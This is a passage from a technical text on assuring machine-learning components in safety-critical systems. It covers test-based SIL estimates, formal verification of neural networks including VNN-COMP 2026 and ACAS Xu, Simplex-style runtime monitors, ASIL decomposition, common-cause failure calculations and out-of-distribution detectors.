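The zero-failure bound gives the following minimum for each SIL, at 95% confidence. The figures reach only the most lenient end of each band.

| Level | Failure-free demands (low demand) | Failure-free hours (high demand or continuous) | Time for 1,000 devices running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 4 months |
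| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34 years |

Braband and Schäbe give the same 300 million hours for SIL 4 but 3 million for SIL 1, which corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 failure-rate band. They say that this many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, so they want assessors to analyse the model itself.

At an average of 30 mph, Waymo's mileage amounts to about 9 million hours. That would be enough to demonstrate SIL 2 if there had been no dangerous failures, but not SIL 3. The comparison is only rough, because other drivers cause some crashes and a dangerous failure does not always cause a crash.

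Testing alone can plausibly establish the failure probabilities required of a low-demand function up to SIL 2, and perhaps SIL 3, if engineers can stage realistic demands cheaply. For functions in continuous use, SIL 1 is realistic, and SIL 2 is possible for mass-produced devices. Testing could also establish the reliability required of the sign detector, whose failures have minor effects.

Systems that process images continuously need a very low error rate per image, because even a small rate produces many errors per hour. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, calculated that a classifier handling ten images per second needs an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours, if every wrong answer counts as a failure. The best image classifiers of the time misclassified more than one in 100 images. Combining several images can relax this requirement, but only to the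 extent that their errors are independent.

The blade camera needs SIL 2 in frequent use, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If a hand comes near the blade ten times an hour, that is one failure per 10 million approaches, and demonstrating this statistically requires 30 million approaches without a dangerous failure. A test rig that moves a dummy hand towards the blade every two seconds would finish in just under two years, and ten rigs would finish in ten weeks. But the dummy hands would also have to wear the gloves, sleeves and bandages of real operators, in the right proportions. If blue gloves were left out, more approaches would not show whether the camera detects them.

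## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

In formal verification, a program called a *verifier* analyses the network's calculations to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs no tester would think of. Unlike a test result, a successful proof does not depend on a sample of inputs, so it needs no confidence level. But it covers only that set and that property, and people have to choose both.

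### Robustness properties and safety properties

A property consists of an input set X and a condition C on the output. A proof establishes that

for every input *x* in X: the output *f*(*x*) satisfies C

Verifiers usually search for a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output violates C. The verifier finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

Most research on image networks concerns *local robustness*. Here X contains every input within a small distance ε of one example, and C requires the network to give all of them the same label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a typical case. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and each number may stay the same or go up or down by one on a scale of 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice any difference between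 the resulting images, but there are up to 3^3072 of them, too many for any test to cover.

A robust network can still be wrong. If the blade camera's network labels a hand in a blue glove "no hand", the blade will keep turning, even though a verifier may well correctly prove that no small change in brightness alters that label.

A functional safety property describes behaviour that prevents a hazard, such as outputting "stop" whenever a hand is within 20 cm of the blade. Its input set covers situations in the workshop, whereas the input set for local robustness covers slight variations on one photograph.

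### How a verifier calculates bounds

The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU is the most common threshold operation in neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the property to prove is that y is always above 0.7.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step:

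1. x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

A lower bound of 0.6 does not prove that y is above 0.7. The bound is too low because it combines values that cannot occur together. The sum reaches 1.3 only when x1 is 0.9, and the difference reaches 0.7 only when x1 is 1.1.

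Keeping the symbols avoids this. Since both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. This is at least 0.8, which proves the property.

It gets harder when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. Let x1 now range from 0.4 to 1.1. The difference z = x1 − x2 then lies between −0.2 and 0.7, and the second ReLU has a bend inside that range. *Linear relaxation* replaces the bent curve with straight lines that enclose it. The line above it connects the two ends of the range:

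ReLU(z) ≤ (7/9) × (z + 0.2)

Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (2 × x1 + 16 × x2 − 1.4) ÷ 9 ≥ 0.644

Interval bounds would give only 0.1 here, so the relaxation helps a lot, but 0.644 is still below 0.7.

*Branch and bound* closes the gap by splitting the problem at the bend:

- If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU passes its input through, so y = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.8.
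- If x1 is less than x2, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.8.

Together the two cases cover every input, so the property holds. A real network may have many ReLUs that need splitting, and each split can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier checks far fewer if it can drop each branch once the bounds are tight enough to prove the property there, and if many ReLUs have inputs that never change sign within the set. The leading tools also adjust the slopes of the relaxation lines to tighten the bounds, and run thousands of branches in parallel on graphics processors.

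### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them to turn left, turn right or do nothing. Its designers first calculated the advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that 45 neural networks then compressed the table by a factor of 1,000. Each network has only 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds.

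In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified ten properties of these networks. One property requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They checked some properties on all 45 networks and the rest on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The problems have since become a standard benchmark. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each solved all 186 within the limit of just under two minutes per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. A deliberately simple baseline tool, which searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits the problem, solved about half.

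### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition, known as VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
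| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall share depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them come from a benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. The table also shows that network size is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, which use more complicated operations than ReLU, were much harder to verify than an image classifier about 2,000 times larger.

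The traffic sign results are the most relevant to a system like the airport sign detector. The properties allowed changes of 1 to 15 steps in each pixel value. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found changes that alter the label in 36 of the 45 problems.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this reduces its accuracy. One group of networks for a standard set of small photographs combines high accuracy with provable robustness. For changes of up to 2 steps per pixel value, the basic network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and a verifier can certify 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even if it were robust, a camera above a blade would be of little use if it misclassified over 40% of ordinary images.

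### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP subtracts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955. According to Agate's developer, a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples and contributed to its poor result, so these counts include errors other than false proofs.

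False proofs are hard to spot because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must produce a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the proof counts as correct. Results on the vision transformer benchmark show why this rule is unsatisfactory. ACT, the tool that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had mostly removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so its 77 extra proofs deserve suspicion.

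Some benchmarks now contain counterexamples that the designers hid, or problems with known answers. The winner's only penalty came from a benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI can evidently write a very capable verifier, but avoiding penalties on these problems does not prove that Vibecheck has no bugs.

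A better safeguard is for the verifier to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In the small example above, the certificate could consist of y = 2 × x2 and x2 ≥ 0.4. Together these give y ≥ 0.8, which contradicts y ≤ 0.7. A checker only has to multiply and add to confirm this. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed such a checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou, using a theorem about contradictory linear inequalities. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

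### A bearing-life estimator for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could support the approval of learned components. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their report from April 2023. Their case study was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so the application is much less critical than collision avoidance.

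Collins contributed the networks to VNN-COMP with three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** disturbing between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40% must not change the estimate too much.
- **Monotonicity:** shifting inputs in a given direction by 5% to 20% must move the estimate in the expected direction.
- **If-then rules:** when the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range too.

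The last two kinds express engineering knowledge about how bearings wear, so they are closer to a functional requirement than robustness is. But the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around individual points from the test data. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems. They found counterexamples for 17, so even these fairly small networks lacked some of the properties their developers had written down.

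EASA concludes that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. It says one of the cases in its follow-up project, MLEAP, was a drone version of ACAS Xu. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to check the local robustness of networks that detect faults on board a satellite.

### From a proof to a safety claim

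Even a correct proof supports a safety claim only if the proven property prevents the hazard, the input set matches the inputs that occur in operation, the installed network computes the same function the verifier analysed, and the surrounding system behaves as expected.

How much a formal proof reveals about a network's safety depends on the property checked. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, describes a Marabou analysis of a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. If the engineers had checked only the first property, their proof would have been valid but would not have revealed this danger.

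An input set can be too small to matter in practice. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly. Its examples include a shift of 0.01 mm and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a motor would probably shake the camera by more than that. An input set can also include images that could never occur. This benchmark gives each pixel its own lowest and highest value, so the set includes combinations of pixel values that no camera movement would produce, and a counterexample may be one of them.

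Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so even the order of additions can matter. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. When the output is close to a threshold, such a difference can change the decision from "stop" to "continue". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify the absence of faults in the software that runs the network. It offers a benchmark of 912 problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, for testing tools that analyse the actual code. A hardware memory fault can also change a parameter after the proof is complete.

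Finally, a proof about one output does not cover what happens over time. Bak and Tran examined whether the ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart over a whole encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs to check. They then worked backwards second by second from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, to find the situations that lead to them.

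The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and near-collisions also occurred with the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove that the rounded system was safe if its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision with the original networks. The proof covers only the rounded system and checks the separation only once per second.

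Random simulation was much less effective. Batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude produced about 17 near-collisions each on average. When the starting altitudes could differ, most batches produced none. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on a separate competition for this kind of closed-loop verification, which VNN-COMP mostly leaves out.

### Control tasks and perception

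ACAS Xu and the bearing estimator have inputs with physical meaning, such as distances, speeds and sensor readings, so an engineer can write "intruder closer than 2,750 metres" as a condition on one number. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements where a known scientific relationship links the function's inputs and outputs. This is hard to show where no such relationship is available.

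For the blade camera, the inputs are pixel values. A property about hands needs a formula that determines, from the pixels alone, whether an image contains a hand. Anyone who had that formula could use it as the detector instead of the network. The same is true of "pedestrian" and "No Entry sign". This problem arises before verification starts, so faster verifiers will not solve it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by industry specialists (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), lists specifying a learned component and verifying it as separate challenges.

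Researchers partly work around the missing definition by training a second network, a *generator*, to produce images from a few meaningful numbers, and verifying the two networks together. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The other network must recover the distance from the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12. Another benchmark combines a generator with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and nine tools solved all 60 problems.

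These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so engineers have to show that the generator represents reality well enough, much as they would for a simulator.

Cofer's proposal for aviation reflects this divide. Networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could support functions up to DAL A, the highest design assurance level, if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense data. Cofer excludes images from this route and considers perception the hardest task to verify, because the networks are large and requirements are lacking.

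### Using a proof in a fault tree or a software argument

A proof does not supply a failure rate, but it can reduce the part of the operational profile that needs one. Suppose a learned controller may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, and a proof covers 99% of demands. The fault tree could then look like this:

```
Controller fails to prevent the accident
└── OR
    ├── Input outside the proved set, and output wrong
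    ├── Input inside the proved set, but the installed
    │   system differs from the verified network
    └── Output satisfies the property, but the property
        does not prevent the accident
```

If the other two events were negligible, the controller could fail on up to 1% of the demands outside the proved set, because 0.01 × 0.01 is one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 failure-free tests, compared with 30,000 without the proof. Testers must draw those 300 from the remaining 1% of demands in realistic proportions. The 99% figure must also be accurate, because if the proof covers only 97%, the same test result allows up to three failures in 10,000 demands.

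A hardware failure rate can cover corrupted memory, but a misunderstood requirement and a bug in the verifier are systematic faults, which are harder to quantify. Engineers have to deal with them through reviews, independent checks and hazard analysis.

This approach suits a controller with five inputs but is almost useless for local robustness on images. Two photographs of the same hand, taken a second apart, usually differ by more than one step in many pixels, so even thousands of proved regions around stored images would contain almost none of the images the camera takes in use. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the proportion of errors in each region instead of proving that there are none. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents another approach, from Collins Aerospace, that uses mathematical guarantees to bound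 a model's error on unseen data.

In an IEC 61508 argument, a proof is evidence against systematic faults, and the standard already includes formal proof among its techniques for verifying software. In aviation, DO-333 supplements the software standard DO-178C and lets formal analysis replace some tests if the method is sound and the applicant justifies its assumptions. Under both documents, a proof needs a precisely stated requirement. A proof that a controller always turns away from a close intruder could fit into this framework, but a proof that one photograph keeps its label would not correspond to any safety requirement.

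### AI-written proofs of conventional software

Much of the code around a learned model has an exact specification. This includes the rule that confirms a sign after six detections in twelve images, the controller that stops the blade, and many runtime monitors. It has long been possible to formally prove such programs correct, but this required a lot of expert work, much of which AI agents now do.

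*VeriBench* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sosso and colleagues in which Claude Code used compiler feedback to solve nearly all of CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Forge, a system by Wei and colleagues that passes AI-written code through three separate verifiers and returns any errors to the model. All 15 runs ended in full verification, after a median of two rounds. Fifteen successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, but a failed run only leaves the developer without a proof, which is not dangerous here. The article wrongly claims that DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 generally require machine-checkable evidence, when all three also accept other kinds.

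The tools are also becoming easier to use. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* gives coding agents direct access to more than 60 verifiers. Emergence AI's *VCG* produces Python programs with proofs for the parts it can verify, and clearly labels the rest. It also rejects *vacuous* proofs, which hold only because their conditions can never occur. For example, "if the pressure is above 2.6 bar and below 2.5 bar, the valve opens" is true of every program, including one that never opens the valve.

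The checker rejects invalid steps whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, so it matters little who wrote it. Engineers still have to trust the checker, the compiler, the hardware, the assumptions about the environment and, above all, the specification. Sosso and colleagues found errors in the benchmark's own specifications, and *VeriBench* criticises earlier tests for supplying the specification, because the model then does not have to find the right theorem.

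Combining such proofs with proofs about neural networks is still awkward. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant, a program for developing and checking mathematical proofs, may crash it. A complete argument for a learned component may therefore consist of several proofs from different tools, and engineers have to check that the assumptions of each match the conclusions of the others.

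In the overpressure trip, a proof can miss a fault at such a boundary. Suppose an AI agent proves that the controller opens the valve whenever the converted pressure reading reaches 2.6 bar. If the program misconverts the reading after the sensor switches to another measuring range, the theorem is still true, but the valve may stay shut while the vessel bursts. To cover this fault, the theorem has to refer to the sensor's raw signal and include the correct conversion for each range. If the same agent writes the program and the specification, it may make the same mistake in both, so an engineer should derive the specification separately from the hazard analysis.

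## Monitors, redundancy and backup systems around a learned model

Engineers can often prove that a conventional controller is correct, but not a neural network that performs the same task better. To get the benefit of both, they can let the network control the machine while conventional software checks its commands and takes over when one would be dangerous. The safety argument then depends mainly on the check and the backup rather than the network.

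### The Simplex architecture

In 1998, Seto and colleagues named this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, one of them, later summarised the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. It has four parts:

```
Sensors ─┬─→ Learned controller ──→ ┐
         ├─→ Backup controller ───→ ├─ Switch ──→ Machine
         └─→ Monitor ─────────────→ ┘
```

The backup controller continuously calculates a safe command. The switch passes on the learned controller's command unless the monitor detects an imminent violation of a safety limit, in which case it passes on the backup's command.

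*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to justify such a design. One is to verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup thoroughly before use. The other is to assume nothing about the backup and check its plans during operation. The system executes a new command only if a safe trajectory will still be available afterwards; otherwise it follows the last safe trajectory it stored. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that this works even when the backup is a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The proof assumes that the checks use an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

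### Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269

This approach is known in aviation as *runtime assurance*. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers it as an alternative to assuring a function fully at design time. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the group that revised the standard. An input manager checks data from unassured sources before the other safety components use it. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. All of these components need the assurance level that the complex function's task requires, so the monitor for a DAL A task must also meet DAL A.

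The recovery function may perform worse than the network, but it must keep the aircraft safe wherever the network operates. The designers also need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour at every operating point. If either is missing at some point, they must develop it or prohibit operation there. For example, if a network can fly a drone at 80 knots but the recovery function is safe only up to 60, the designers must limit the drone to 60 knots.

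The monitor does not have to examine the network. In an example from the German Aerospace Center, the monitor compares a cargo drone's position with a permitted area. If the drone leaves that area, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can fly over a populated area. The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function with little recertification. This would be useful for learned models, because retraining can change parameters throughout a network.

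### Supervision functions in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers similar material for industry in general. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers can add a backup that does not use AI, limit the model's outputs with a supervision function, or combine several models by voting. They can also use these measures together.

A supervision function that keeps outputs within a safe range is sometimes called a *safety cage*. If the range is too narrow, the system behaves like the cage and the learned model adds nothing. A fixed range is also unsuitable for machines with inertia, because a command can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable limit is

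*d* − *v*² ÷ (2*a*) ≥ 0

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the available deceleration. At 20 m/s and 7 m/s², the car needs about 29 metres to stop. The supervision function has to brake before the left-hand side reaches zero, with some margin for delays. Control engineers call a function like this a *barrier function*. It marks out a set of states that the system can always avoid leaving, under stated assumptions about the brakes and the road.

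### Safe states, time and simple checks

A backup needs a safe state to bring the system to, which for the blade machine is a stopped blade. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes a car safe. That is reasonable when a driver can take over, but a driverless car on a motorway has to keep steering, so its backup must at least be able to drive it to a safe place to stop.

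The system also needs enough time to reach the safe state. Suppose a hand can move at 1.6 metres per second and the blade takes one second to stop. The monitor then has to trigger when the hand is still 1.6 metres away. To trigger at 20 cm, the monitor and brake together would have to stop the blade within 0.125 seconds.

Finally, the check should be simpler than the task. Comparing a drone's position with a map is much simpler than flying the drone, but checking whether the camera network has missed a hand is about as hard as finding the hand. A light curtain, a row of beams across the opening, doesn't need to recognize a hand because it stops the blade whenever anything interrupts a beam. This means that a piece of wood may also stop the blade. If the curtain is acceptable despite this, the network is no longer necessary for safety; otherwise, there may be no simple check.

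*Perception Simplex*, an architecture for automated driving, checks only whether an obstacle exists. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that it uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guaranteed range is therefore (*y* − *b*) ÷ *k*, which sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the algorithm detects an obstacle 0.5 metres high from 40 metres away. Allowing half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², a car could then travel at about 46 mph. For an obstacle 0.2 metres high, the range falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 20 mph.

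The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

In a car, the monitor's required level depends on how much credit the learned component receives. ISO 26262 allows designers to split a requirement between two channels, which it calls *ASIL decomposition*. For ASIL D there are three permitted splits:

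| One channel | Other channel |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM (no ASIL) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, each pair adds up to 4. This is only a memory aid, because the levels are not quantities and can't be added.

The channels must be redundant, meaning each can satisfy the original requirement by itself. They must also be sufficiently independent, so designers have to show that no plausible single cause disables both and that a failure in one does not spread to the other.

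A learned component treated as QM receives no safety credit, so the other channel has to meet ASIL D. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) state the same rule for both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. The monitor takes on the full integrity level originally assigned to the learned component, and engineers must analyse both common-cause and cascading failures. F3269 follows the same logic for aircraft.

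### The FAME proposal

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes a less demanding combination. Its framework, FAME, pairs a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor that developers could verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified way to reach a safe state. Yang and Wang describe this as a form of ASIL decomposition.

Assigning ASIL B to the monitor would be a permitted decomposition only if the learned component also met ASIL B. Yang and Wang add the monitor because the component is hard to verify, and they do not show that it meets ASIL B. If the component counts as QM, the monitor must meet ASIL D, two levels higher.

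Their experiment also raises doubts about redundancy. They tested YOLOv4, a neural network for detecting objects, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their safety rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program converted it into a monitor. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

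| Scenarios | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 100 | No false alarms |
| Rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians | 100 | Network failed in 31 runs, monitor detected 29 of the failures |

The monitor detected 93.5% of failures, but there were only 31, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. A high detection rate is also to be expected, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network's output broke the same safety rule that the monitor checks. In one of the detected failures, the network still detected the pedestrian but with lower confidence for three frames.

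In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that a true pedestrian must not receive the label "statue". But a car can't check this rule because it has no access to the true label, which is what the network is there to estimate.

The monitor detected a case in which glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, because it tracks objects over time and was already tracking that person. If the pedestrian had first appeared during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier track from which to detect the failure. It therefore cannot satisfy "do not hit pedestrians" by itself, which decomposition requires. The monitor is useful as a diagnostic for unstable detections, but developing it to ASIL D instead of ASIL B would not supply the missing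 information.

### Calculating a common-cause failure

Suppose two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 demands, and the machine stops if either detects the hazard. If their misses are independent, both miss in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one demand in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as glare. The *beta-factor model*, a standard method for common-cause failures, treats these separately:

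P(both miss) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.00005 and the independent part is about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, which is 51 times the result for independent channels. The shared part makes up 98% of this total, so even eliminating the independent failures would reduce it by only about 2%.

A third channel does not help much either if the same causes affect it. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous failures of three or more independent learned components might count as safe faults, which need no further measures. But if 5% of each component's failures came from causes common to all three, they would still fail together on about 5 in 100,000 demands.

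The value of β is hard to establish because engineers have to estimate dependency parameters from rare failures (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of one channel's misses are shared by the other, testers need to observe 59 misses by the first channel, none of them shared. At one miss per 1,000 demands, that takes about 59,000 demands. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 5 in 100,000 takes about 60,000, so splitting the calculation into *p* and β does not reduce the testing. Using the one-in-a-million figure without testing the pair means assuming that the channels fail independently.

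### Why separately developed channels fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate with each other, implemented the same specification for a missile-defence calculation. On one million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from a few difficult geometric calculations.

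Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They generated 69 programs from the original specification, using different agents, models and programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed an initial screening. In 429 of a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

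Majority voting among three programs still cut failures by a factor of about three. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

Neural networks also have causes of failure in common, including their training data, labelling rules and architecture. If the correlation between the misses of two channels is ρ, then

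P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, the correlation ρ has almost the same effect as β. A correlation of 0.05 again gives about 5 joint misses in 100,000, and a correlation of 0.7 gives 70.

Measured correlations are often well above 0.05. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same house-price data. The errors of every pair were positively correlated, and three of the model types had correlations above 0.7 with one another. These were errors in predicted prices, not missed hazards, so the correlations should not be used directly in the formula. In a test on small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Using different architectures can therefore help,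 though the models were deliberately simple and had only 2,000 training images.

More accurate models may make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Both papers studied language models, so the trend may not apply to neural networks that process camera images, but designers should check for it before they replace two redundant detectors with more accurate ones.

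For object detectors, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes measuring the overlap directly. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog, and that two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The share of objects found by at least one detector is two thirds, and the share found by both is one third. No voting rule can recover the dog, because neither detector found it. Designers can use this measure to see how much voting could achieve at best before they choose a rule.

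The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends combining redundancy with diversity in development teams, labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, hardware and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation cannot show this, because it can bound the rate of joint failures only under the conditions it includes.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

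Designers can also add a diagnostic that flags inputs on which the network may be unreliable. An *out-of-distribution detector* compares each input, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It might flag a blue glove if the training images contained nothing similar.

Whether an input is unfamiliar does not determine whether the network will make an error. A network may classify an unfamiliar glove correctly and miss a familiar one in poor light. Lohn also found that performance declines gradually as inputs move away from the training data, so there is no clear point at which a monitor should trigger an alarm.

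Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how much these detectors help. They used YOLOv8, a more recent object detector, to find people in photographs. Each monitor rejected images it classified as unsafe, with a threshold set to reject 5% of the images that YOLOv8 handled correctly. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. The table shows the share of people it found in the images each monitor accepted.

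| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar image types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The out-of-distribution detectors GRAM, KNN and ViM made almost no difference on ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own method, KGFP, on examples of YOLOv8's successes and failures. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model. It helped considerably on ordinary photographs, but YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted.

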